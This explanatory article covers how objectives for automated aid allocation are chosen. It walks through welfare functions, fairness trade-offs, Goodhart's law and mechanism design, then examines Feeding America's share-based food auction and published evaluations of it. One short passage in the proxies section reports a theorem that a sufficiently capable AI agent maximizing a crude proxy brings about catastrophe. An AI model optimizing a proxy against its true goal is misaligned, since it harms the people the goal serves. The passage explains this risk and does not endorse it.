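# Choosing the Objective When AI Allocates Scarce Aid: Lessons from Food Banks and Organ Exchange

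## What an allocation objective is, and why the choice changes who gets help

Aid allocation is the division of a limited supply of food, organs, money or services among people who together need more than there is. Software now does part of this work. In the United States, food banks bid for truckloads of donated food in an online auction, and kidney exchanges use optimization programs to decide which living donors give to which patients. Both kinds of system have operated for about two decades, long enough for participants to learn how to exploit the rules and for administrators to rewrite them. As with these systems, people must specify what counts as a good allocation, and how much weight each person's need gets, before an AI system can allocate aid well.

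That statement is called an *objective*. It consists of the quantity that the system makes as large as possible and the limits, or *constraints*, that it must respect. A fleet of six trucks is a constraint, and so is a rule that every district receives at least one delivery a week. A *weight* is a number that sets how much one recipient, attribute or goal counts against another, as when a planner counts one meal for a child as one and a half meals for an adult. Nobody can measure the relief of hunger directly, so the objective usually contains a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in such as pounds of food. *Gaming* means changing reports or behaviour to gain under the rule without having the greater need it is meant to detect. For example, a clinic might list a patient as sicker than she is to move her up a queue.

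The obvious objective can be the wrong one. *On the Efficiency-Fairness Trade-off* (Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis, 2012) gives the example of organs from deceased donors. Medical models can predict how many quality-adjusted life years (years of life, marked down for poor health) an organ would add for a given patient. Maximizing the total years added, a seemingly natural objective, may work against patients of a certain age or with unusual physiology. Similarly, reassigning landing slots in bad weather to minimize the total cost of delay might leave a single airline with most of the delay. Bertsimas and colleagues observe that designers often choose the objective ad hoc, while researchers concentrate on how to optimize it afterwards.

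### The main objectives

Economists write such an objective as a *social welfare function*, a formula that combines the benefits of all recipients into one score. Let uᵢ be the benefit to recipient i, for i from 1 to n. The benefit may be people fed, life years or any other measure that suits the case, and a recipient may be a person, a hospital or a district. Chen and Hooker (2020), in *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in an Optimization Model*, assess the main candidates for this function from the model builder's point of view.

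The *largest total* objective maximizes u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ, so a unit of benefit counts the same whoever receives it. Philosophers call this criterion utilitarian, and much of the technical literature calls it efficiency. A *weighted total* objective maximizes w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ, where the planner picks the weights w.

The *max-min rule* maximizes the smallest of the benefits u₁, …, uₙ. Its best-known defence comes from the philosopher John Rawls, who imagined people choosing social rules behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing which position they would occupy. Rawls argued that a rational person would accept a policy that left her at the bottom only if she would have been even worse off under any other. He meant the argument for the basic institutions of a society, but Chen and Hooker think it extends plausibly to allocation in general, provided that efficiency is also considered.

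Max-min scores a plan only by the benefit to the worst-off recipient. Two plans that both maximize this benefit score the same, even if one leaves the second-worst-off recipient far better off. Lexicographic max-min, or leximax, fixes this by maximizing the smallest benefit, then maximizing the second smallest while holding the first fixed, and so on.

*Lexicographic order* generalizes that device. The designer ranks the goals and uses a lower goal only to break ties between plans that do equally well on every higher one, just as the second letter of a word matters in a dictionary only when the first letters agree. With goals f₁ and f₂ in that order, plan x beats plan y if f₁(x) > f₁(y), or if f₁(x) = f₁(y) and f₂(x) > f₂(y). A weighted total can imitate this ordering if each weight is far larger than the next. Chen and Hooker warn that the weights that reproduce leximax differ so much in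 size that the computation becomes unstable.

The *Nash product* objective maximizes u₁ × u₂ × … × uₙ, the product of all recipients' benefits. Doubling the smallest benefit raises the product as much as doubling the largest, so a fixed amount of aid counts for more when it goes to someone who has little. Any plan that leaves someone with nothing scores zero. The mathematician John Nash derived the rule in 1950 from axioms about how two parties bargain. Chen and Hooker doubt that this derivation makes the result fair. One axiom requires the choice to stay the same when one party's benefits are rescaled, which arguably rules out the comparisons between people that any judgment of fairness depends on. The bargaining argument also measures each benefit as a gain over what the party would have if talks failed, so an unfair starting point can lead to an unfair outcome.

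The largest total, the Nash product and max-min all belong to one family, *alpha-fairness*, which *Operational Research* (2023), a survey of that field, traces to Mo and Walrand (2000). The planner chooses a number α of zero or more and maximizes

(u₁^(1−α) + u₂^(1−α) + … + uₙ^(1−α)) / (1−α),

or, when α is exactly 1, log u₁ + log u₂ + … + log uₙ. At α = 0 the formula is the plain total. At α = 1 it selects the same plan as the Nash product, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. As α grows without limit, the formula approaches max-min.

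α also has a reading as a rate of exchange. If recipient j has more than recipient i, one extra unit for i makes up for a loss of (uⱼ/uᵢ)^α units by j. Suppose j has three times as much. Then a unit for i is worth one unit from j at α = 0, three at α = 1 and nine at α = 2. Chen and Hooker still find α hard to choose in practice, since the number has no meaning outside the formula. They prefer a margin in the same units as the benefit, an idea from earlier work by Hooker and Williams: recipients within that margin of the worst-off count as disadvantaged and get priority. A margin of zero gives the largest total, and a large enough margin gives max-min. A relief agency can at least argue about whether the margin should be 200 people or 2,000.

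### Two districts and 40 truck-hours

Suppose a relief agency has 40 truck-hours to serve two districts, each with 3,000 hungry people. Serving 100 people takes one truck-hour in district A and three in district B. If the agency serves a people in A and b in B, then a + 3b ≤ 4,000, and neither a nor b can exceed 3,000.

An hour reaches 100 people in district A and 33 in district B. To maximize the total served, the agency finishes A first, which takes 30 hours, and spends the last 10 hours serving 333 people in B. Under max-min, it spends 10 hours in A and 30 in B, serving 1,000 people in each. Under the Nash product, it spends 20 hours in each, serving 2,000 people in A and 667 in B. Serving one more person in B would then mean serving three fewer in A, which is exactly the trade that α = 1 allows when three times as many people are served in A as in B.

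| Objective | Served in A | Served in B | Total | Loss against the largest total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest total (α = 0) | 3,000 | 333 | 3,333 | 0% |
| Nash product (α = 1) | 2,000 | 667 | 2,667 | 20% |
| Equal share of the attainable maximum | 1,714 | 762 | 2,476 | 26% |
| Alpha-fairness with α = 2 | 1,464 | 845 | 2,309 | 31% |
| Max-min (α → ∞) | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 40% |

The middle row is a rule that Kalai and Smorodinsky proposed in 1975 as an alternative to Nash's. It gives each party the same fraction of the most it could get if it were the only one. With all 40 hours, A could reach 3,000 people and B only 1,333, and the hours are enough to give each four-sevenths of its maximum. A planner could defend any row below the first as the fair one. *A Unified Framework for Analyzing and Optimizing a Class of Convex Fairness Measures* (2022) states that no measure of fairness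 is universally accepted and that different measures can lead to very different decisions.

With a weighted total, a small change in weight can send every truck to one district. If each person in B has a weight of 2.9 against 1 in A, the best plan still serves 3,000 people in A and 333 in B. If the weight rises to 3.1, every truck goes to B, and the plan serves 1,333 people there and none in A. No weight makes an even split the single best plan, because a weighted total sends each hour wherever it scores highest until need there runs out. Changing α, by contrast, can have no effect. Every value from 0 to 0.5 gives the same plan as the largest total, so a planner who raised α from 0 to 0.5 as a concession to fairness would not redirect any trucks. A lexicographic order with "most people served" first and "smallest gap between districts" second would also change nothing, because only one plan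 serves 3,333 people and so there is no tie for the second goal to break.

The last column of the table is the *price of fairness*, a term Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis coined in 2011. If S is the largest attainable total and F is the total under the fair rule, the price is (S − F)/S. In the example, moving from the largest total to max-min gains 667 people in B and loses 2,000 in A, for a price of 40%. The measure rests on a value judgment, because it compares plain totals and so gives a person in the neglected district the same weight as anyone else. Bertsimas and colleagues therefore also track the opposite loss, which is how much less the worst-off party receives when the planner pursues efficiency. In the example, this loss is two-thirds, from 1,000 people to 333.

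Their 2012 analysis shows that the worst-case price of fairness rises with both α and the number of parties, n. The share of the total that remains shrinks roughly in proportion to n^(−α/(1+α)), which is 1/√n for the Nash product and 1/n for max-min. Cao and Ding (2023), in *Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness*, sharpened the limits for the Nash product and extended those for max-min to parties whose maximum benefits differ, as A's and B's do. An actual allocation may come nowhere near these worst cases, so an agency has to compute the loss on its own data. *Asymptotic Max-Min Fair Allocation with Random Utilities* (2026) cites an earlier construction in which, under restrictive assumptions, a max-min allocation comes close to the best possible total as the problem grows.

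### A trade-off that moves with circumstances

The largest total, the Nash product, max-min and alpha-fairness each treat inequality the same way whether supplies are ample or nearly gone. Hospitals change their priorities when supplies run short. In normal times doctors often treat the sickest first, but New York State's 2015 guidelines for ventilators in an influenza pandemic make saving the most lives the primary goal. *Endogenous Inequality Aversion* (Echenique, Mekonnen and Yenmez, 2026) builds this shift into the objective.

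A simple switch between two rules can contradict itself. Suppose that the rule is to maximize total survival in a crisis and to help the worst-off otherwise. With one ventilator and two patients, giving it to the stronger patient may raise overall welfare above the crisis line, where the rule favours the weaker patient; giving it to the weaker patient may bring welfare back below the line. Echenique and colleagues remove the contradiction by requiring that the welfare level that selects the criterion equal the level that the criterion then produces. In their simplest version, welfare v satisfies

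v = (1 − v) × (average survival) + v × (survival of the worst-off).

The better things are, the more the worst-off count.

They apply this to patients who have either a 10% or a 50% chance of survival, which a ventilator doubles. Treating a strong patient adds 50 percentage points and treating a vulnerable one adds 10, so maximising total survival always means treating the strong first. If there are ventilators for 40% of patients, the best policy changes when 17.5% of patients are vulnerable. At that share, treating the strong first gives an average survival of 63% and leaves the worst-off at 10%, treating the vulnerable first gives 56% and 20%, and the two policies score the same. The planner should treat the vulnerable first when their share is smaller than this, and the strong first when it is larger. Once the vulnerable outnumber the ventilators, some of them go without under any policy.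 The lowest chance of survival then stays at 10%, so treating the vulnerable first reduces the average without raising the minimum.

The 17.5% depends on the assumed survival rates and link between welfare and concern for the worst-off, so no hospital should copy it. The direction of the shift is also open to dispute. Echenique and colleagues work out the reverse case, in which priority for the worst-off rises as conditions deteriorate, and find real policies that fit it. During the Asian financial crisis of 1997, Indonesia's government directed scholarships to the poorest students and block grants to schools in the poorest districts. Both the ventilator pattern and the Indonesian one can be modeled mathematically, and which one food aid should follow in a famine is a moral question.

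### Proxies and private information

So far the benefit uᵢ has been whatever the planner cares about. In practice it is a proxy, so Goodhart's law applies: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." This wording comes from Marilyn Strathern's *'Improving ratings'* (1997). In the two-district example, the proxy is the number of people served. Crews under pressure to raise that number could put less food in each parcel and serve more people without reducing hunger.

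The harm from optimizing a proxy depends on the proxy's errors. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) reviews results in which optimizing a proxy remains useful as long as extreme values of the true goal are more common than extreme errors. As extreme errors become more common, searching hard for high scores finds mostly options that score well because of errors, and further searching becomes useless and then harmful. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) contains a related theorem about AI agents. A sufficiently capable agent that maximizes a proxy brings about catastrophe unless the proxy carries an astronomical amount of information about the true goal, whereas an agent with limited capabilities can improve on present performance with a crude proxy. Both works concern idealized optimizers. They give an aid agency reason to recheck its proxy whenever it installs a stronger optimizer,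 but they cannot be used to predict when the old proxy will fail.

Goodhart's law would cause trouble even if everyone told the truth, but allocation has a further difficulty because the program often needs facts from people with a stake in the result. In the example, the planner knew how many hours each district requires. If the districts had supplied those figures, either could have shifted the split by misreporting them. The program would still have done the arithmetic correctly, but better arithmetic can't fix the problem that the districts' reports would depend on the allocation rule.

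*Mechanism design* is the study of rules that give good outcomes when participants hold private information and pursue their own ends. The economist Leonid Hurwicz founded the field in 1960 by treating an institution as a game in which participants send messages and a fixed rule assigns an outcome to every possible set of messages. Maskin (2007), in *Mechanism Design*, describes it as the engineering side of economics. Most economic theory predicts the results of existing institutions, whereas in mechanism design economists start from a desired result and work out whether any institution could produce it.

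A rule is *incentive compatible* if no participant gains by misreporting or withholding. Many sensible-looking rules fail this test. The Nobel Prize's *Asymmetric information and economic institutions* (2007), a public guide to the prize Hurwicz shared with Eric Maskin and Roger Myerson, explains why using the sale of a piano. Erika owns the piano and Peter may buy it. Each names a price, and if Peter's is higher, they trade at the midpoint. If both bid honestly, they trade whenever Peter values the piano more than Erika does. But Erika does better by asking for slightly more than her true value, because she gets a better price on the sales that still happen and loses only those that would have earned her almost nothing. Peter has the same reason to bid low. If their valuations are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, they trade in the best equilibrium only when Peter's exceeds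 Erika's by at least a quarter.

No rule can recover all the lost trades. Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that when both sides take part voluntarily and report their valuations, no incentive-compatible rule produces a sale in exactly the cases where one is worthwhile. The revelation principle extends this result to every other kind of rule, because some rule that asks for reports and gives both sides a reason to report honestly can match the outcome of any mechanism. The designer of an allocation system may therefore have to accept less than the optimum a fully informed planner could reach, and look for the rule that comes closest to it. Feeding America, the US food bank network, looked for such a rule in an auction where food banks bid for donated food with an artificial currency called shares.

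## How Feeding America replaced a need formula with bidding

Until 2005, Feeding America allocated donated food using a formula and phone calls. Manufacturers and retailers offered it their surplus by the truckload, and between 2000 and 2004 its staff assigned 200 to 220 million pounds of this food a year to about 210 regional food banks, which supply local pantries and soup kitchens. Most of the published record of this system and its replacement is an insider's account by Canice Prendergast, a University of Chicago economist who helped design the replacement. *How Food Banks Use Markets to Feed the Poor* (Prendergast 2017) describes both systems, and *The Allocation of Food to Food Banks* (Prendergast 2015), an early draft of a later paper, gives more detail on some of the rules.

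### The queue

Each food bank had a *goal factor*, a measure of the need in its service area relative to the nation. Staff multiplied it by the total pounds available to get the food bank's *goal pounds*, the amount it should receive. In a year with 200 million pounds to give out, a food bank with 1% of national need had a goal of 2 million pounds. Staff then ranked the food banks by how far each had fallen short of its goal. When a load came in, they telephoned or emailed the food bank with the largest shortfall. It had four to six hours to accept or decline, and paid for the transport if it accepted. If it declined, staff offered the load to the next in line.

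Feeding America counted a refused load as if the food bank had accepted it, so a food bank that turned down 30,000 pounds of unwanted soft drinks moved down the queue as far as one that took them. It did this because donors wanted their warehouses cleared quickly, and it wanted to keep those donors. The exception was fresh produce, which spoils fast, so staff usually offered it first to the food bank nearest the donor and left it out of the count.

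The penalty weakened the only signal a food bank could send about what it needed. In *Choice by Design*, Altmann uses Feeding America's later bidding data to simulate the queue, and estimates that food banks were about three times as willing to accept a given load in the queue as they are under the auction. They did not know when the next offer would come, so they took food that others could have used better. The calls were also slow. According to Altmann, staff could try around ten food banks before the load had to go back to the donor.

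### What equal pounds left out

The queue's objective was to offer every food bank the same number of pounds per client, and by that measure it worked. In Prendergast's figures, a food bank with a 1% higher goal factor received 1.01% more food. But pounds were a poor proxy for the food's value to the people who ate it.

The formula counted a pound of potato crisps the same as a pound of frozen chicken, although crisps are less nutritious and cost more per pound to transport. Feeding America did not know enough about food banks' preferences to assign each food its own value. Staff sometimes improvised by skipping a food bank's next turn for meat if it had just received hamburgers. Food bank directors mostly trusted the staff's motives, but some worried about how their food banks fared when staff used discretion.

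Staff also could not tell what food banks already had, because Feeding America supplied only about a quarter of their food. The rest came directly from local manufacturers, distributors and shops. Staff once offered potatoes to the Idaho food bank when it had a warehouse full of them. "I'm sick of potatoes," its director told Prendergast, according to Marketplace's *How a market system helps Feeding America distribute food* (2025). Eggs and milk could spoil if they went to a food bank whose refrigerators were full. The network called food banks *food rich* if they had good contacts with local donors and plenty of staples, and *food poor* if they had too little of everything. Staff might suspect that Los Angeles had more food per client than Idaho, but they lacked the data to support a policy that members would accept as legitimate.

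Prendergast argues that food banks' choices are informative only when asking for one thing reduces the chance of getting another, which means that each food bank needs some kind of budget. Simply asking food banks what they wanted would not have solved the problem, because every director would say yes to chicken if it meant giving up nothing else.

### A market that its critics helped to design

In 2004 Feeding America formed a task force to redesign the system. Most members were food bank directors, joined by three Feeding America staff members and four University of Chicago academics. Many of the directors distrusted markets, since food banks serve people whom the market economy has left behind. "I am a socialist. That's why I run a food bank," John Arnold, who directed one in western Michigan, told Prendergast. Arnold agreed to listen but said he was against the idea. Over more than a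 year of meetings, it became clear that the directors' main fear was practical. They worried that small food banks would lose to large ones, because the details of markets often favour the strong.

The task force considered charging real money. Food banks already charged pantries for some food, and having to pay gives a buyer a reason to take only what it can use. But with real money, a food bank's budget would have depended on its fundraising, and food banks in the poorest areas might have had the fewest potential donors. With artificial money, bids would still show which food each food bank wanted, and Feeding America could set the budgets by need.

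Prendergast credits the directors and staff with seeing pitfalls that he and the other academics had missed. The task force's food bank and staff members also persuaded the rest of the network, which voted for the proposal by a wide margin. Feeding America named the auction the Choice System. Food banks practised on a demonstration version for three months before the auction opened on 1 July 2005. In the published version of *The Allocation of Food to Food Banks*, Prendergast (2022) estimates that the reallocation raised the value of the food by 21%.

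### The new measure of need

Need still decided how much each food bank could spend, so the task force also revised the goal factor. The old formula, as Prendergast's drafts give it, added an area's share of the US population to its share of the nation's poor:

old goal factor = (area population / US population) + (area population in poverty / US population in poverty).

The published 2017 paper describes the old measure differently, as a count of the poor adjusted for how often people in three income bands used food banks. The drafts present that kind of adjustment as the change made in 2005. Their new formula uses three groups: people below the poverty line (P₁), people between the line and 185% of it (P₂), and everyone above that (P₃):

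new goal factor = (0.73P₁ + 0.22P₂ + 0.05P₃) / (the same sum for the whole United States).

The weights reflect how much each group uses pantries and soup kitchens. One person below the poverty line counts as much as 3.3 people just above it, or nearly 15 people in the top group.

Suppose two areas each have 500,000 people. The first has 100,000 people below the poverty line, 100,000 between the line and 185% of it, and 300,000 above that. Its weighted population is 73,000 + 22,000 + 15,000 = 110,000. The second has 50,000, 150,000 and 300,000 people in the same groups, which gives 36,500 + 33,000 + 15,000 = 84,500. Both have 200,000 people below 185% of the poverty line, but the first receives 30% more shares. The gap would have been larger under the old formula, which gave people just above the poverty line no more weight than the rich. If one person in eight nationally were poor, the first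 area's old goal factor would be 44% higher than the second's.

A food bank cannot raise its goal factor by exaggerating its need, because the formula uses population statistics and national usage weights rather than the food bank's own reports. However, usage is only a proxy for need. If members of a group go hungry because they cannot reach a pantry or are ashamed to visit one, the group's weight will be too low. The formula also omits local donations, so two areas with the same incomes get the same budget per person even if one receives more donated food.

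### Bidding, and the protection of small food banks

Feeding America gives out *shares* in proportion to the goal factor. Food banks can spend them only in the auction and cannot sell them for money. Unspent shares neither earn interest nor lose value. The auction covers only food that donors leave to Feeding America to allocate. When a donor names a particular food bank, the food still goes there.

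On a typical day in the system's first decade, food banks could bid on about 50 truckloads of roughly 25,000 to 30,000 pounds each. The directors worried that in a continuous auction, a large food bank could assign an employee to watch the screen and outbid everyone at the last minute, which a food bank with two employees could not do. Food banks therefore submit sealed bids by noon or 4 pm Central Time on weekdays, and staff post every load at least two hours beforehand. The highest bidder wins and pays what it bid. In a tie, the load goes to the food bank with the highest goal factor.

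Prendergast had argued for a second-price auction, in which the highest bidder pays only the second-highest bid. Bidders then have less reason to bid below their true value, because their bids affect whether they win but not how much they pay. In the task force's first-price auction, a food bank gains by bidding a little under its true value, just as Peter does when he bids for the piano. The group accepted this because "you pay what you bid" was easier to understand.

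Many small food banks could use only a quarter of a truckload, so the rules let several food banks bid jointly and split a load. A truckload of the most popular food might also cost more shares than a small food bank had ever held. Food banks below the median goal factor can therefore borrow, interest-free, up to the estimated cost of a highly desired load. They repay with at least half of the new shares they receive each night and cannot borrow again until they have cleared the debt, which keeps them from relying on credit indefinitely. Directors who found online bidding intimidating could describe their needs to a Feeding America employee, who would bid for them.

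Small food banks also bid less often on any one kind of food, so they had less experience of how much to bid for it. Feeding America adjusts the number of shares each year in proportion to the pounds of food on offer, so that past prices are a reliable guide. The adjustment ignores quality, so a year with more peanut butter and fewer crisps would still shift prices.

### Midnight redistribution and the food rich

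At midnight, Feeding America returns the day's spent shares to all food banks in proportion to their goal factors. If food banks spend 10,000 shares in a day, one with 2% of the total goal factor receives 200 that night, whether or not it bought anything. Task force members had feared that large, food-rich food banks would take all the best food. Under this rule, the more those food banks spend, the more shares the others receive. Prendergast remembers that one director was delighted to realize that if Los Angeles outbid everyone for a load of chicken, "we really get their shares that night". Receiving shares daily also meant that food banks didn't have to stretch a monthly budget.

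The task force wanted to offset food richness more directly but could not agree on how to measure it. For any statistic, such as the number of large food producers in an area, someone could name an exception. One food bank, for example, was close to a major distributor and still food poor. The members decided to treat a food bank's own sales as a sign of food richness. The Choice System lets a food bank auction food it already has, and the winning bid goes to the seller instead of to all food banks at midnight. The task force reasoned that a food bank with food to sell probably had more than enough, so it put a 10% tax on these sales, which means a seller whose load fetches 1,000 shares keeps 900.

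The tax is poorly targeted, since a food-poor organization owes it when it trades a truckload of fish for a larger quantity of pasta, while a food-rich one that never sells owes nothing. It also discourages resale, which the task force wanted to encourage because it brings more food into the system. Feeding America also limits savings. It gives no more shares to a food bank that has accumulated 200,000, on the grounds that the food bank does not seem to need them.

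Feeding America could also have inferred how rich each food bank was from its purchases and adjusted budgets to match. The directors firmly opposed this, according to a later draft of *The Allocation of Food to Food Banks* (Prendergast, 2016). Their refusal also prevented a form of gaming, since a food bank that knew its purchases would affect its budget would have had a reason to buy as a poorer one does.

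### Unwanted food and unmeasured hardship

Negative prices replaced the old penalty for refusals. A food bank can bid as low as −2,000 shares, and when a negative bid wins, Feeding America gives the food bank that many shares to collect the load. The load goes to whichever food bank asks for the fewest shares. This keeps donors' warehouses clear without pressuring any particular director. At first, the rules allowed negative bids only from a load's second day, so that small food banks that did not check the website daily had time to see the offer.

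Produce was again an exception, with a minimum price of zero. It was so plentiful that negative produce prices might have made the average price of a day's food negative, and the midnight redistribution would then have taken shares away from food banks. The task force thought its members would not accept this. Food that a food bank put up for resale could not sell at a negative price either, because no outside donor needed it collected.

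The task force created a Fairness and Equity Committee of food bank directors to help food banks facing hardship that the goal factor did not measure, such as a hurricane, a factory closure or a high cost of living. The committee could raise a food bank's goal factor by up to 50% for up to three years, and it received the proceeds of the resale tax. Under the queue, Feeding America's staff had moved such food banks up the list at their discretion. The task force gave that power to the food banks' peers and limited it.

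### What the auction implicitly maximizes

Feeding America wrote rules for bidding without writing a formula for the total benefit, but under some conditions a market with fixed budgets has an implicit objective. Suppose the Idaho and Philadelphia food banks have 600 shares each, and four truckloads of cereal and four of potatoes are for sale. A load of cereal is worth 10 to either food bank. A load of potatoes is worth 5 to Philadelphia and nothing to Idaho, which has a warehouse full of potatoes.

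With cereal at 200 shares a load and potatoes at 100, Idaho buys three loads of cereal. Philadelphia buys the fourth and all the potatoes. Both have spent all their shares, no food remains unsold, and each has food that it values at 30. The product of these two values, called the Nash product, is 900, the highest that any division of this food can reach. An equal-pounds rule would give each food bank two loads of each food, worth 20 to Idaho and 30 to Philadelphia, for a product of 600. The market reaches the highest product without anyone having to ask Idaho about its potato supply.

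If Idaho's budget doubles to 1,200 shares, the prices rise to 300 and 150. Idaho then gets all the cereal, worth 40, and Philadelphia all the potatoes, worth 20. The market now maximizes a product in which Idaho's benefit counts twice: u₁ × u₁ × u₂. Garg, Tao and Végh (2024), in *Approximating Competitive Equilibrium by Nash Welfare*, give the general result, which Edmund Eisenberg and David Gale proved in 1959 for benefits that simply add up, as in this example, and which Eisenberg extended in 1961. If participant i has budget bᵢ, the market maximizes

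u₁^b₁ × u₂^b₂ × … × uₙ^bₙ,

or, equivalently, b₁ log u₁ + b₂ log u₂ + … + bₙ log uₙ. Each budget acts as a weight. Because Feeding America sets budgets by goal factor, each person below the poverty line would add 0.73 to the weight on her food bank's benefit, and each person in the middle group 0.22. The two areas of 500,000 people would have weights in the ratio 110,000 to 84,500.

The theorem requires that goods be divisible, that buyers treat prices as given, and that doubling the amount of everything exactly double the benefit. In equilibrium, as *Matching Markets* (2021) sets out for the 1959 case, each buyer spends its whole budget and every good sells out. The real auctions violate all of these conditions to some degree.

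Winning twice as much food does not double a food bank's benefit, because the fourth truckload of potatoes helps less than the first and most of its supply comes from elsewhere. Garg and colleagues show that this lack of proportionality alone does limited damage. As long as extra food never becomes more valuable as a food bank gets more of it, a market equilibrium achieves at least 69% of the highest possible Nash score, measured as a weighted geometric mean of the benefits.

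Some food-rich food banks never spend all their shares, because even a load they can get for zero shares costs money to transport. In effect, they give up part of their weight, and prices fall for everyone else. This helps food-poor food banks and partly corrects budgets that ignore what each food bank gets from other donors.

Food also comes in whole truckloads, and food banks bid on all of a session's loads at once and cannot make one bid depend on another. Altmann notes that similar loads can substitute for each other. A food bank that wants one load of pasta and sees two on offer must bid on one and risk getting none, or bid on both and risk having to store both. Prendergast argues that with 210 food banks and many close substitutes, no bidder can influence prices much. That is plausible for the market as a whole but less so for a single load, since in the first seven months the average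 load drew three bids and more than half drew at most one.

The same auction maximizes total benefit instead of the Nash product in Prendergast's 2016 model, which assumes that a few scarce foods, such as cereal, are worth the same to every food bank however much it already has. Food banks can then trade cereal for staples much as people trade with money. Budgets determine who gets the cereal but don't change the total benefit. An administrator who wants to know which objective the auction maximizes therefore has to find out how quickly extra food loses its value.

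In *Mechanism Design with Delegated Bidding*, Aggarwal, Mertzanidis and colleagues (2024) question the rule that the highest bidder wins. In their model, food banks bid on behalf of clients whose tastes differ. If the highest bidder takes all of each item, the worst equilibrium can fall short of the best possible Nash product or max-min result by any factor, however the designer sets the budgets. They propose keeping budgets proportional to the number of people served but dividing each item in proportion to the bids, so that a food bank that places 30% of the shares bid on a load gets 30% of the food. All bidders pay what they bid, and the worst equilibrium reaches at least half of the best Nash score. These are worst-case results for a one-shot model with divisible goods, not estimates of what Feeding America loses. Splitting every truckload would also require more trips, which the food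 banks would have to pay for.

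## What the food auctions achieved and what had to be changed

Within seven months of the launch in July 2005, 97% of food banks had won at least one load. Together they had bought 192 million pounds of food, compared with the roughly 140 million that Feeding America would have moved by that point in a normal year. Prendergast reports these figures and adds that food banks handed their bidding over to Feeding America's staff only when a director was on holiday.

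It is hard to say how much of the extra food the auctions brought in. About 12 million pounds came from food banks reselling food through the new system. They might otherwise have given some of that food away, since they had already been passing 86 million pounds to one another informally. The auctions could also have attracted new donations. Staff could accept loads they would once have refused for fear of not placing them in time, and donors whose warehouses emptied sooner had more reason to give. Supply had been steady before the launch and then jumped, which fits this explanation.

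But Prendergast had no similar network that had kept its queue to use as a comparison. Hurricane Katrina, which struck in August 2005, could have raised donations by itself. In his 2016 draft, Prendergast also cautions that some of the food would have reached charities by another route. Volume later fell from 359 million pounds in 2008 to 291 million in 2012 under much the same rules.

### A few prized loads or many cheap ones

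Under the queue, every pound of food had counted the same. Prendergast calculated that in the auctions from 2005 to 2011, a food bank could buy 49 pounds of fresh produce for the price of one pound of cereal. Sutton reports in *How to actually feed America* that the economists had guessed cereal would be worth about six times as much as broccoli, but the ratio turned out to be nearer 35. Food banks already had plenty of produce from local donors, so one more load was worth little to most of them. A low price can also mean that few food banks were competing. Produce is available almost every day and needs refrigerated transport, so a food bank in Tennessee that badly wants a nearby load can expect to win it with a tiny bid.

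At these prices, food banks could trade quality for quantity. Prendergast divided foods into expensive and cheap, and called food banks food rich if they bought more of the expensive food than average and food poor if they bought less. An equal division would have given the average food bank 573,000 pounds of expensive food and 1.91 million pounds of cheap food a year. If both groups had spent the same proportion of their shares, the food rich would have taken 685,000 pounds of expensive food and 1.15 million pounds of cheap food, while the food poor would have taken 514,000 pounds of expensive food and 2.3 million pounds of cheap food.

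Food-rich food banks left more of their shares unspent, so food-poor ones ended up with 66% more of the cheap food and 10% more of the expensive food than under an equal division. John Arnold, the self-described socialist on the task force, became one of the keenest buyers of cheap loads. Prendergast could not see food banks' other supplies, so he classified them as rich or poor by what they bought. The figures are consistent with cereal buyers having fuller warehouses, but they don't prove it.

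The auctions did worse than the queue by the queue's own standard of equal pounds per client. Pounds no longer rose in step with the goal factor. Prendergast found that a food bank with a 10% higher goal factor received only 4.3% more food. Larger food banks, which tend to have more local donors, chose better food or left shares unspent. In the version of the paper published in 2022, Prendergast reports that small food banks acquired 72% more pounds per client than large ones, "at little nutritional cost". An administrator who still judged fairness in pounds would have concluded that the new system was unfair to large food banks, even though they had chosen to take less.

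Prendergast's accounts differ on whether the gains came from lasting differences between food banks or from passing ones. In the 2016 draft, he attributed over 80% of the gain to lasting differences. In 2017, he put more emphasis on short-term needs. Food-poor food banks bought 20% more cheap food over five years than an equal division would have given them, but 94% more when he reclassified food banks over two-month periods. This matters when choosing between a market and a formula, because an administrator could learn lasting differences once and write them into the formula, but would have to keep asking about needs that change from month to month.

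### Simulating the queue

Altmann had more detailed data, which covered 26,617 auctions from January 2014 to October 2017 and included losing bids. His main difficulty was that he could not see what food banks had in stock. A food bank that stops bidding on pasta may have lost interest in it, or may have just received a truckload from a local factory.

He inferred food banks' stocks from how they bid after winning a load. In the days after a win, a food bank was 35% less likely to bid on food of the same storage type, but only 3% less likely to bid on other types. This suggests it was short of space for that food, since a shortage of shares would have made it bid less often on every type. If it soon started bidding again, it was probably handing the food out quickly and receiving little of it locally. Food banks were also choosier when more loads were available. A food bank had a 3.5% chance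 of bidding on any particular load of dried food when ten were on offer, and about a 1.3% chance when thirty were.

Altmann used these patterns to estimate stocks, storage costs and the value of each kind of food together. His program drew plausible stocks given the bids, re-estimated the values given those stocks, and repeated the two steps many times. The estimates covered the 90 food banks that won at least 50 loads each and together received 94% of the food. Changes in stocks accounted for 93% of the variation in bidding that remained after he allowed for lasting differences between food banks. A planner who knew every food bank's usual tastes but not its current stocks would therefore often have sent the wrong load.

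Altmann then simulated the old queue and several other rules with the same food banks and food. He measured the value of each outcome in shares, weighted food banks by goal factor, and converted the result into the daily amount of auctioned food that would have the same value. Zero means that Feeding America allocates nothing.

| Allocation rule | Value to food banks (equivalent tons a day) | Food placed (tons a day) | Distance (thousand miles a day) |
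|---|---|---|---|
| Auctions held together, as now | 320 | 300 | 18.0 |
| Auctions held one load at a time | 270 | 295 | 20.4 |
| Offers to every food bank, nearest first | 240 | 307 | 9.7 |
| Queue with no limit on offers | 232 | 303 | 23.6 |
| Old queue, up to ten offers | 215 | 227 | 18.3 |
| Offer to the nearest food bank only | 64 | 62 | 0.5 |
| Random assignment, almost no refusals | −383 | 320 | 45.7 |

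Altmann reports that welfare was 32.7% higher under the auctions than under the queue, which is the gap of 105 tons divided by the auctions' 320. Relative to the queue's 215 tons, the increase is 49%. On average across the simulations, 87.9% of food banks were better off with the auctions. The others tended to have low goal factors and had done well under the queue by accepting almost anything that other food banks refused.

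The evidence that the auctions helped is stronger than the evidence on how much they helped. Prendergast's published estimate of the gain was 21%, while his 2016 draft put it at the value of almost one extra pound of food for every pound allocated. Altmann also left out fresh produce and assumed that the supply of donations stayed fixed.

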